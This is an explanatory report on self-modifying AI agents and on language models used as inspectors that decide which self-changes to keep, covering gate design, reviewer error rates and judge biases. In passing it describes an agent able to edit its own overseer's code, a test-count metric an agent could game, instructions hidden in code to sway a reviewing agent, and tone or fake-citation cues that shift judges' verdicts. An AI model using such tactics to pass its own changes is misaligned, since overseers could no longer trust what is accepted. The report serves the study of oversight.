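# Language models as teachers and inspectors of self-modifying agents: how reliable their feedback is, and what default-accept gates do

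## What does it mean for one language model to supervise another that changes itself?

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that proposes changes to its own prompts, code, training settings or weights, and uses the changed version in later runs. Current ones are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting neural network that powers chatbots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as an LLM plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the LLM's prompts, runs its tools and tracks its progress through a task. An agent can change either part, though rewriting the harness takes far less compute than retraining the model.

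An agent that modifies itself can write changes faster than people can check them, so developers increasingly give another language model the job of deciding which changes to keep. That model may advise the agent, review its proposals or score the results. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without people once it starts, but allows the loop to include outside teacher models, critics and verifiers. How well this supervision works depends both on how often the supervising model is right and on what the system does when that model objects to a change, expresses doubt or gives no answer.

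### The loop

Systems of this kind run some version of the same five steps.

1. Propose. The agent works on a task and leaves a record of what it did and what happened. A model, often the agent's own, reads that record and writes a candidate change to the agent.
2. Evaluate. A test suite, a benchmark, an LLM reading the change, or some mixture of these produces a score or a verdict.
3. Decide. A rule turns the score or verdict into "keep" or "discard".
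4. Persist. If the rule says keep, the system stores the changed version.
5. Repeat. The next round starts from a stored version.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent after round *t* + 1 as the candidate if the system accepts it, and otherwise as the unchanged agent from round *t*.

A coding agent that repairs a bug changes the program it is working on, and if it also saves a note to itself ("run the database tests first in this repository"), it changes itself too. The two changes look alike, but a passing test is evidence only that the repair works under the conditions tested, and gives little evidence about whether the note is useful. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a successful repair may leave behind a lesson that is too general, and a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis. To show that the agent improved, someone has to run the old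 and new versions on fresh tasks with the same budget and compare their average scores.

### What can change, and what can change back

Prompts, rules and stored notes are the easiest to inspect because they are written in ordinary language, and restoring the old file removes the change. But readable text can still have effects that a reader wouldn't predict. Zhou and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, which gave a coding agent memories from earlier tasks and did no better than the same agent without them. Its developers suspected that the memories distracted the agent.

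Code is nearly as easy to handle. A reviewer can read the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed), test the new code, and undo the change with version control. But the size of a diff is a poor guide to its importance, since a one-line edit to the order of an agent's steps can affect every task it later attempts.

Hyperparameters are the numerical settings that govern training. Changing the learning rate, for example, means editing a single number, but an inspector can learn almost nothing from that edit about what the resulting model will do. Restoring the old number also doesn't undo any training the model has already done with the new one.

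Changes to weights are the hardest to supervise. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and no person or machine can usefully read a diff of them, so the inspector has to test behaviour instead. Reversing a change requires a saved copy of the earlier weights and discards everything the model has learned since, both good and bad. Zhou and colleagues order the targets of change similarly, from assets such as memory and tools, through the agent's architecture, to model parameters. Deeper changes influence more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse. Of the 108 methods in their survey, 51 mainly change assets, 43 the architecture and only 14 the parameters.

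Restoring an old version, in all four cases, leaves untouched whatever the agent did in the meantime.

### Teacher, inspector and gate

A supervising model can act as a teacher or an inspector. A teacher steers the agent by giving it advice, tasks, scores or training settings. An inspector gives a verdict on a proposed change. The gate is the rule for keeping or discarding a change based on verdicts or scores. It need not involve a model, and is often a few lines of code that developers may not think of as a design choice.

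The same feedback from an inspector can affect the agent differently depending on the gate's default. Suppose an inspector writes that a change is probably fine but that it could not check one of the files. A default-accept gate keeps the change because it received no valid objection. A default-reject gate may discard it, since it keeps a change only if it receives sufficient positive evidence. The same applies when a call to the inspector times out.

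A false acceptance keeps a bad change, and a false rejection discards a good one. The table shows 100 invented proposals, 60 good and 40 bad, with a gate that always follows the inspector's verdict.

| | Inspector approves | Inspector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Bad changes | 12 (false acceptances) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

If a good change counts as "positive", the inspector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good changes it approves, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad changes it rejects, here 28 of 40, or 70%. Both rates are necessary because an inspector that approved everything would have a perfect TPR and be right about 60 of the 100 changes, but would be useless because it would reject none of the bad ones.

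The number of bad changes that get in depends on the inspector's two rates, the share of proposals that are bad, and the gate. In the table, 12 of the 66 kept changes are bad, about 18%. If only 20 of the 100 proposals had been good, the same inspector would have approved 18 good changes and 24 bad ones, so most of the changes the agent kept would have been bad. The gate matters when the inspector's replies go missing. If no reply had arrived for ten of the 28 bad changes that the inspector rejected in the original table, a default-reject gate would still have let in only 12 bad changes. A default-accept gate would have let in those ten as well, for a total of 22.

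### From proof to benchmark scores

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of which self-modifications to accept a central challenge of the field. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the best-known early answer, which is also the strictest. It describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. The program starts with an ordinary method for acting in the world and a second routine that searches for proofs. This routine generates possible rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. If the proof succeeds, the program runs the rewrite. Utility is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

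A proof that a rewrite is better than "leaving the code as it is" must also show that switching now is better than waiting, because a machine that keeps its current code goes on searching and may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

This is the strictest form of default-reject gate. If the axioms are true, it never makes a false acceptance. But it does make false rejections, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, because the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether no proof exists or it lacks the time or memory to find one. For agents built on a language model, that means practically every improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which sounds like an obvious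 gain for a coding agent but may confuse the agent in other setups if it is optimised for one. No proof settles whether the tool helps, but running the agent on some tasks gives at least an indication.

Two systems from 2025 made that substitution. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presents the simpler one, an agent that edits its own Python code, runs each new version on a set of benchmarks and stores the result. The best version so far then writes the next one. The ranking gives half the weight to the benchmark score and a quarter each to cost and running time. Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the share of problems solved rose from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repair jobs. Scores varied widely between versions, with version 9 solving 47%, version 13 only 27% and version 14 the 53%. Because the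 system always builds on the best version so far, a weak version stays on file without necessarily doing further damage. On mathematics and science questions, where the underlying model was already strong, the gains were marginal.

The same system also had a different kind of LLM supervisor, an "overseer" that checked on the running agent every 30 seconds by default. It could send the agent a message or, in serious cases, cancel the run, but it had no role in deciding which versions to keep. The agent could also edit the overseer's code.

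The Darwin Gödel Machine relaxes the rule further. It admits to its archive any new agent that compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score. The system uses scores when it picks parents for the next round. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, agents that already have many working offspring are less likely, and every agent has some chance. A chosen parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one feature and builds it into its own code. To save money, the system tests new agents in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, each new agent tries 10 tasks, those that pass this check try 50 more, and only strong candidates go on to a total of 200.

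After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the harness, which gained finer editing tools, repeated attempts, and a step in which a model compares candidate solutions. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a rule that accepted only versions that outscored their parents would have discarded both.

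A benchmark score is only a proxy for an agent's ability to improve further, and Wang and colleagues found that a high-scoring agent can have unproductive descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed, hand-written step to instruct each parent how to look for improvements. Other systems can edit their own improvement procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, Gödel Agent, which replaces pieces of its own code while running, a technique called monkey patching. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups it with the later "hyperagents" of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Hyperagents*, 2026), which put the part that solves tasks and the part that writes changes into one editable program. In the main hyperagent experiments, however, the researchers kept parent selection and evaluation outside the agent's control,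 partly for stability and safety.

### A small case: Loom

Those systems mostly use benchmarks to evaluate changes. In Loom, a hobby project, a language model reviews the change itself. This report's only source on Loom is the developer's blog post, *It Rewrote Itself* (2026), so the details rely on one person's account.

On 17 March 2026, an agent in an isolated container edited its own source code. It made two private functions public so that tests could call them, wrote 63 lines of tests and committed the result. A second agent, outside the container, fetched the change and ran 236 tests, all of which passed. It then sent the diff to a language model and asked whether the change did what the task description required and whether it introduced bugs, vulnerabilities or regressions. The model returned APPROVED with high confidence, and the second agent merged the change into the main version.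 The process took 56 seconds, and no person edited any files.

The agent in the container was the proposer, and the reviewing model was the inspector. The gate required both passing tests and an approval, so it was default-reject. The task was easy and was chosen because it was safe.

Sixteen attempts failed before this one succeeded, mostly for mundane reasons such as a timing bug, exhausted API credit, and a model that read every file but wrote nothing. In a more interesting failure, an earlier agent shortened a tool description to save tokens, and its change passed every test. The reviewer rejected it because the diff also contained housekeeping edits that the container had made automatically. The developer considered this a false rejection and rewrote the review prompt to ignore such edits.

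That was a sensible repair, but it made the inspector more lenient, and the developer had not yet tried it in adversarial scenarios. There was some reason to do so, because Loom's measure of progress rewarded the number of tests, and the developer worried that an agent could write the same trivial test a thousand times and claim improvement. The one change that got through consisted mostly of new tests. They appear to have been real tests, but the score alone could not have distinguished them from trivial ones.

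### What a wrong verdict does to the next round

In ordinary evaluation, a judge's grading error makes the reported score wrong but doesn't change the model being tested. In this loop, each accepted change becomes part of the agent that writes the next proposal. For example, one of the two functions that Loom's agent edited reads test counts from test output. If a faulty edit to that function had passed, later versions might have misread their own results.

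Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine without its archive, so that each round built on the latest version still able to edit code, and found that one poor self-modification made later improvements harder. The *Hyperagents* experiments included a variant in which every new version automatically replaced the old one. Over five runs, its median test score for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper stayed at 0.0, compared with 0.71 for the full system. These results are only suggestive evidence about gates, because removing the archive also removes the variety of versions to build on.

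A transfer test in the same work gives more direct evidence about the proposer, the part of the agent that writes changes. Zhang and colleagues moved evolved agents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Moving only the proposer produced a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 from moving only the part that solves tasks and 0.63 from moving both. Good changes to the proposer evidently carry over to new tasks, and bad ones presumably do too, although the experiment did not test bad ones.

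Small error rates also add up. With the hypothetical inspector from the table, 18% of kept changes are bad. If errors were independent, an agent that had kept ten changes would have about an 87% chance of having at least one bad one. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because an agent damaged by one bad change may well propose worse changes afterward.

A self-modifying agent can recover from errors when something outside it exposes them. In one hyperagent run, an edit meant to make the paper-reviewing agent less harsh went too far. The next version accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. The drop was recorded in the agent's stored notes, and its next edit tightened the criteria. This correction was possible because the agent's decisions could be compared with the conferences' actual decisions. If the only measure of a change is another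 model's opinion, a similar overshoot might well look like progress.

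## How often does a model inspector accept a bad change or reject a good one?

Error rates for model inspectors vary too much between studies for a single figure to be useful. In a 2025 experiment, most models approved more than three-quarters of the bad items they judged. In a 2026 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also in the 2025 experiment, rejected up to 88% of the good items.

### Judges that approve almost everything

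*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of programming advice. Each model wrote comments to help high-school students fix mistakes in 366 faulty Python programs, then classed all the models' comments as valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. To provide the right answers, human experts labelled the nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models.

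Most of the 14 judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges.

Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the labelled comments were invalid. On that mix, a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% is right about 91% of the time, while a program that approved every comment would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than half of the bad comments but would score only about 82%, so a developer who chose a judge by accuracy would choose the program that approves everything.

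*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar problem in a simpler task, marking answers to trivia questions. Judges that agreed with human markers more than 90% of the time could still give a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human one. The judges also tended to mark underspecified answers leniently.

### Reviewers that reject working code

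In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found the opposite tendency. They gave five models a written requirement and a Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. The models judged one correct and one buggy function for each of more than 700 tasks. They saw no test results and could not run the code.

The experiment compared three prompts. The "verdict" prompt required only a yes or no. The "explain" prompt also required a short reason, and the "full" prompt required a reason and a corrected function whenever the answer was no. The table gives the results on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. The false acceptance rate is 1 − TNR, and the false rejection rate is 1 − TPR.

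| Model | Prompt | HumanEval: false acceptance | HumanEval: false rejection | MBPP: false acceptance | MBPP: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Verdict | 2.4% | 26.2% | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| | Explain | 0.0% | 58.5% | 0.0% | 74.1% |
| | Full | 0.0% | 73.2% | near 0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict | 8.5% | 25.6% | 10.3% | 34.7% |
| | Explain | 7.3% | 23.2% | 11.1% | 35.1% |
| | Full | 5.5% | 34.1% | 7.7% | 39.6% |
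| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict | 2.4% | 26.2% | 6.6% | 58.5% |
| | Explain | 1.2% | 34.1% | 6.9% | 55.7% |
| | Full | 0.6% | 36.0% | 5.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict | 17.1% | 57.3% | 3.6% | 74.7% |
| | Explain | 6.7% | 86.6% | 0.4% | 91.9% |
| | Full | 6.1% | 84.1% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Verdict | 6.7% | 35.9% | 5.3% | 60.9% |
| | Explain | 14.6% | 31.1% | 7.1% | 47.8% |
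| | Full | 4.9% | 48.8% | 4.3% | 74.3% |

Moving from the verdict prompt to the full prompt raised false rejections for every model on both benchmarks. For GPT-4o on MBPP, the change eliminated nearly all 19 false acceptances but raised false rejections from 184 to 451. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects, and it made Mistral Small more likely to approve programs. QuixBugs, a smaller set of algorithm problems, produced more false acceptances. With the verdict prompt, Mistral Small approved 40% of its buggy programs and rejected 40% of its correct ones.

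Some of the false rejections may be defensible, because the short requirements can be ambiguous and a model that read one differently from the benchmark's developers would count as wrong. But ambiguity seems to be only part of the problem. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the models' explanations for false rejections by their main complaint. In almost half, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, the model relied on a requirement it had invented.

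In a self-modifying loop, the proposer may act on these explanations, and if it believes a false rejection, it will try to fix code that already works. Even when the models correctly rejected a buggy function, their explanations described the visible symptom in more than 90% of cases but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark.

The error rates in the two studies would lead to very different results for an agent that proposed 20 good changes and 80 bad ones. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would approve 19 of the good changes and 60 of the bad ones. GPT-4o with the full prompt, at its MBPP rates, would approve two good changes and almost no bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the verdict prompt, at its HumanEval rates, would approve 15 good changes and two bad ones.

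### Threshold and discrimination

An inspector can become stricter without getting better at telling good changes from bad ones. Suppose it gives each change a doubt score and rejects those above a cutoff. The scores form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for good changes is centered on 0, and the curve for bad changes is centered on some higher number.

| Average score of bad changes | Cutoff | TPR | TNR |
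|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 93% |

Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 0 is a shift in threshold that makes a lenient inspector harsh without changing the information in its scores. In the last row, the scores of good and bad changes lie further apart, and this gain in discrimination allows both rates to be above 90% at once.

The same arithmetic in reverse gives the distance between the two averages from any measured TPR and TNR. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on HumanEval, the distance is about 2.0 with both the verdict prompt and the full prompt, so the longer prompt apparently only moved the cutoff.

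By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have caught more errors in the study by Jain and colleagues simply by being stricter. Its rates imply a distance of about 1.1, and so do a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. The comparison is rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and those two percentages are the limits of what most judges achieved, not one judge's results.

Code-review agents face the same trade-off. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that agents designed to identify every hidden issue could report so many spurious issues that the real defects were hard to pick out.

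### Why the two studies disagree

Differences in threshold explain only part of the conflict. The feedback judges were more lenient, but they were also worse at telling good items from bad. The three commercial models in Jin and Chen's study had distances of 2.0 to 2.6 on HumanEval with the verdict prompt, roughly twice the figure for the feedback judges.

The age of the models can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o took part in both studies. When it judged feedback, its TPR was at least 83.8% and its TNR at most 53.5%, since those were the lowest TPR and the highest TNR among the 14 judges. When it reviewed functions, its TPR never exceeded 74%, and its TNR was at least 96% on both benchmarks in the table.

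The task is a more likely reason. A function either meets its requirement or fails on some input, but a comment to a student can sound helpful and still be wrong, and to find the mistake a judge has to work out what the student intended. The bad comments were also real mistakes by capable models, so other models may well have judged them correct. A note or rule proposed for a self-modifying agent is probably more like the comments than the functions.

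The low share of bad items makes the judges' accuracy look better, but it doesn't directly explain their TNR, which counts only the bad items. The difference in prompts could matter more. Jain and colleagues also asked for an analysis before each verdict, so asking for reasons doesn't always make a judge harsh. However, they attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and included a worked example of a valid comment, while Jin and Chen's full prompt required a repair after every rejection. Neither team tried the other's wording on its own task, so the effect of the prompt is uncertain.

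Neither team's judges could run code. Jain and colleagues gave their judges the test results for the student's program, but those results proved only that the program was faulty, which the judges already knew.

Jin and Chen then tested the effect of running the code. When a model rejected a function and proposed a fix, their system ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o had written. The system changed the verdict to an approval if both versions passed and behaved the same way, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if only the original passed. If only the fix passed, the rejection stood. If both failed, the system went back to the benchmark's tests and let the model judge again, up to twice.

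Average false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptances rose only slightly for most models. On HumanEval, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections fell from 46.0% to 8.7% and its false acceptances rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. Its discrimination improved, with the implied distance growing from 2.2 to 3.2.

But the system had access to the benchmark's own tests, which are close to an answer key. A developer with tests that good would have little need for a model to judge whether the function worked. On QuixBugs, where the tests were often shallow, false acceptances rose by 2.5 points for most models. The experiment therefore supports running code where good tests exist, but it is weaker evidence about changes that have no tests.

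### Reviewers from 2026

Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025. Three benchmarks from 2026 test newer reviewers on known defects, but none measures how often those reviewers reject sound changes, so there is no comparable pair of error rates for the 2026 frontier models.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces the largest benchmark, CRBugBench, which is built from real code changes that introduced bugs. People confirmed each bug, either while reviewing the change or after it was merged. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in one of its five most serious comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

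Part of that improvement came from writing more comments. Opus 5 made about six per review and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the top comment counts, the average success rate rises from about 36% to 42%, a much smaller gain. The extra comments found real bugs, but the benchmark contains no changes known to be sound, so the number of false alarms among them is unknown. A gate that treated any comment as an objection would probably block nearly everything Opus 5 reviewed.

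*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested security reviews on SecPRBench, a benchmark of 265 real changes that left security flaws in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Of eight models, MiniMax M3 found the fewest flaws, 32.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.6 found the most, 78.1%. Newer models again did better. With the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found.

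SecPRBench also includes a repaired version of each change, but its results on these versions don't measure how often reviewers reject a good change. The LLM judge that graded the reviews credited a finding only if the flaw it described was still in the code. It credited none on the repaired versions, which doesn't show whether any reviewer wrongly reported the removed flaw. Reviewers still reported findings on the repaired versions, and Grok 4.6 reported only 4% fewer than on the flawed ones. Some of these findings may be right, since a repaired change can contain other flaws, so Yang and colleagues don't treat them as false alarms.

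A reviewer can also object to a bad change for the wrong reason. In 68% of the misses on SecPRBench, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A gate that only counted objections would still have blocked the change, but the proposer would have received the wrong diagnosis and might have resubmitted the change with the flaw intact.

The lowest scores come from *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on 174 known defects in Python projects. The best systems found about a third of them. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which are well behind the current frontier, and they worked mainly from the diff. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of these defects when it criticised and revised its own reviews, and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people discovered only after a change was merged. This rough comparison suggests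 that the low scores are due more to older models than to an unusually hard test.

In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues also found that reviewers' success rates fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from one company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks. Many changes to an agent's harness are probably also hard to judge from the diff, because a small edit can affect steps that the diff doesn't show. The reviewers could run code, but did so in only about 8% of their turns and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

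### Correcting a measured approval rate

A developer who knows an inspector's TPR and TNR can estimate how many proposals are really good. Let *g* be the true share of good changes and *P* the share that the inspector approves. Approvals consist of the good changes that it passes and the bad ones that it misses:

*P* = *g* × TPR + (1 − *g*) × (1 − TNR)

Jain and colleagues use this equation to correct the scores that lenient judges give. Solved for *g*, it becomes:

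*g* = (*P* − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Suppose an inspector with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% approves 93% of an agent's proposals. Then *g*, the share of proposals that are good, is (0.93 − 0.75) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1), or 0.18 / 0.21, which is about 86%. So 14% of the proposals are bad, and about 11.5% of the approved changes are still bad, so the inspector has filtered out very little.

The estimate is also sensitive to small errors, because dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in *P* by almost five. If the 93% came from a sample of 400 proposals, sampling error would be about 2.5 points in either direction, which would make *g* wrong by about 12 points. An error in the TNR also changes the estimate. If the true TNR were 20% instead of 25%, the same approval rate would imply that 81% of the proposals were good.

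The divisor, TPR + TNR − 1, is the difference between how often the inspector approves good changes and how often it approves bad ones. As it approaches zero, the approval rate stops carrying information about quality. This can happen with harsh inspectors as well as lenient ones. Llama 3.1 with the explain prompt accepted only 0.4% of the buggy MBPP functions and only 8.1% of the correct ones. Its divisor is 0.077, so an error of one percentage point in *P* would move the estimate by 13 percentage points.

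To get steadier estimates, Jain and colleagues fitted the equation to all 14 judges and all 14 feedback-writing models at once, using human labels to anchor the results. The largest error in the estimated share of valid comments was 15.8 points without labels and averaged 1.2 points with labels for five of the feedback-writing models.

The correction method assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR stay the same whichever model it is judging. This is a strong assumption for a self-modifying agent, because its later mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than its earlier ones. The prompt also has to stay fixed, since rewording it was enough to cut GPT-4o's TPR on MBPP from 64% to 12%. A developer who relied on this method would need people to label fresh samples from time to time.

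### Could agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. He says agents now write code faster than people can read it, so human reviewers become a bottleneck and start to approve whatever looks right. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a study at Microsoft concluded that review seldom catches deep errors in logic. Monperrus would let independent agents approve routine changes and have people review high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which someone must be legally accountable.

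The argument about speed is persuasive, especially for an agent that can propose changes to itself all night. The claim that agents already review as well as people is weaker. Monperrus offers no new experiment, and much of his evidence concerns agents that fix reported problems. Those agents usually start with a description of the bug, whereas a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong.

Monperrus accepts that a model may silently approve a defect, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change goes in. More reviewers do catch more flaws. On SecPRBench, the three leading models together found about nine in ten, but all eight models together still missed 23, far more than Yang and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were independent. Requiring unanimous approval would also reject more good changes, since any one reviewer could block them. Someone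 could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code itself, and Monperrus acknowledges that no complete defence against this exists.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, want agents to do much of the work while people keep control of the main decisions, which they argue preserves judgment, accountability and a team's understanding of its own code. They also cite evidence that reviewers with AI assistance find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and that developers rely too heavily on AI output. This evidence is a reason to distrust AI reviews, but it also suggests that a person who starts from an AI's comments isn't much of an independent check.

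In CRBugBench, Opus 5 alone found 71.9% of the bugs, and adding the original human reviewers' findings raised the total to 82.1%. That gain depends partly on how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark, since half of its bugs are ones that human reviewers had caught. Even so, Opus 5 missed about a fifth of those. The models were better than people at catching severe bugs but worse at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain. Yang and colleagues conclude that fully automated review is defensible only for narrow changes with minor consequences. In CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues likewise advise developers to use agents as assistants and not as gates, although they tested weaker models.

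Monperrus also keeps human review for high-risk changes, so the disagreement is about who should approve ordinary ones. A self-modifying agent's edits to its own proposer would be hard to call ordinary on either view, because the effects of a bad edit can spread far.

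## What besides quality changes a model judge's verdict?

A model judge's verdict on a change can depend on things unrelated to its quality. These may include the order in which two versions appear, the tone of a description, or a note about the author. When an irrelevant feature shifts verdicts systematically, researchers call the effect a bias.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from error. A judge makes an error if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it failed to assess the answer. If it accepts 7 only when a fake reference is attached, it is biased. Judges with similar accuracy can differ in bias. Two of the scoring models tested in the paper each judged about 83% of ordinary answer pairs correctly, but adding irrelevant features overturned 23% of one model's correct verdicts and 11% of the other's.

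### How researchers measure a bias

The usual way to measure a judge's bias is to have it choose between two answers, then change one feature that shouldn't matter and have it choose again. The share of verdicts that change is a first estimate of the bias. This estimate can be too high because a judge may also change some verdicts when given exactly the same prompt twice.

To measure the effect of an irrelevant cue, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, count the verdicts that change when the cue is present and subtract the number that change on a plain repeat. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts on a plain repeat, and the cue alone would reverse 20. When the cue is present, chance turns about 2 of those 20 back and changes about 8 of the other 80, so 26 verdicts differ. Subtracting 10 leaves 16, which is below the true 20. The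 method can therefore understate a bias but shouldn't overstate it. They call an effect a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100.

Quality is hard to hold fixed when the cue being tested is part of the wording. An experimenter can swap the order of two answers without changing a word, but giving an answer an angry tone means rewriting it, which may make it less clear. The result also depends on which answer contains the cue. If a fake citation is always in the worse answer, a judge biased against citations will look robust because its bias pushes it towards the right verdict.

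### Order, length, citations, tone and popularity

Lukassen and colleagues summarise the early findings. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that model judges of chat assistants favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. In 2024, Koo and colleagues found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons, and Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting swayed both models and people. Ye and colleagues then collected twelve biases in a benchmark called CALM.

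In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests and three of their own on two of CALM's original judges and five current ones: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They instructed every judge to ignore the order and length of the answers. The table shows how many verdicts in 100 each cue changed, beyond those that changed on repetition alone.

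| Irrelevant change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Say that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add a fake citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add a fake citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
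| Rewrite one answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

Position bias, the best known of these, has almost gone. Claims about popular opinion have also lost most of their force.

Length still affects the verdict, but the 2026 judges mark padded answers down, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured them. This penalty may be partly fair, since the padding was redundant and arguably made the answers slightly worse. Citations show the same reversal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better answer 36 percentage points less often when an invented citation was added to it. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so this penalty may also be partly justified. Only a test with real citations could show whether the judges penalise those too.

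Tone has the largest effect. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their conclusions. The 2026 judges chose the better answer 55 to 77 points less often when it was the one rewritten, but rewriting the worse answer hardly changed their choices. Both answers in each pair were meant to be correct and differed mainly in clarity, so rewriting the better one could remove its advantage. The effect also varied between rewrites, from changing almost no judge's verdict to changing nearly every judge's.

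This dependence on placement probably explains why Zhou, Huang and colleagues found much smaller effects of tone. They added the favourable emotion to the worse answer, so a judge that marks down emotional language would easily keep its correct verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed only 5.5% of its correct verdicts.

Their results on race and gender need a similar check, because any odd opening sentence might have had some effect. OpenAI's o4-mini changed 25.5% of its correct verdicts when the better answer began with a statement of the author's race, and 18.9% when it began with the author's gender. In a separate experiment, Lukassen and colleagues included a neutral note, "software engineer", and found that notes about identity changed no more verdicts than this one did. The two experiments used different models and wording, so their results don't flatly contradict each other.

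The developer of a self-modifying agent can easily control the order in which an inspector sees two versions, but the proposer usually sets the tone of the change description. An apologetic or excited description could plausibly affect the inspector in the same way, although these experiments didn't test code changes.

Cheaper judges may bring back the old biases. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. The median 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much to run, which makes typed models attractive for an agent that constantly proposes changes. All eight had a position bias, which affected 8 to 24 verdicts in 100. Two of them are built on Qwen3.8-27B, and claiming that a majority preferred one answer changed 26 and 27 in 100 of their verdicts, compared with 6 in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B itself.

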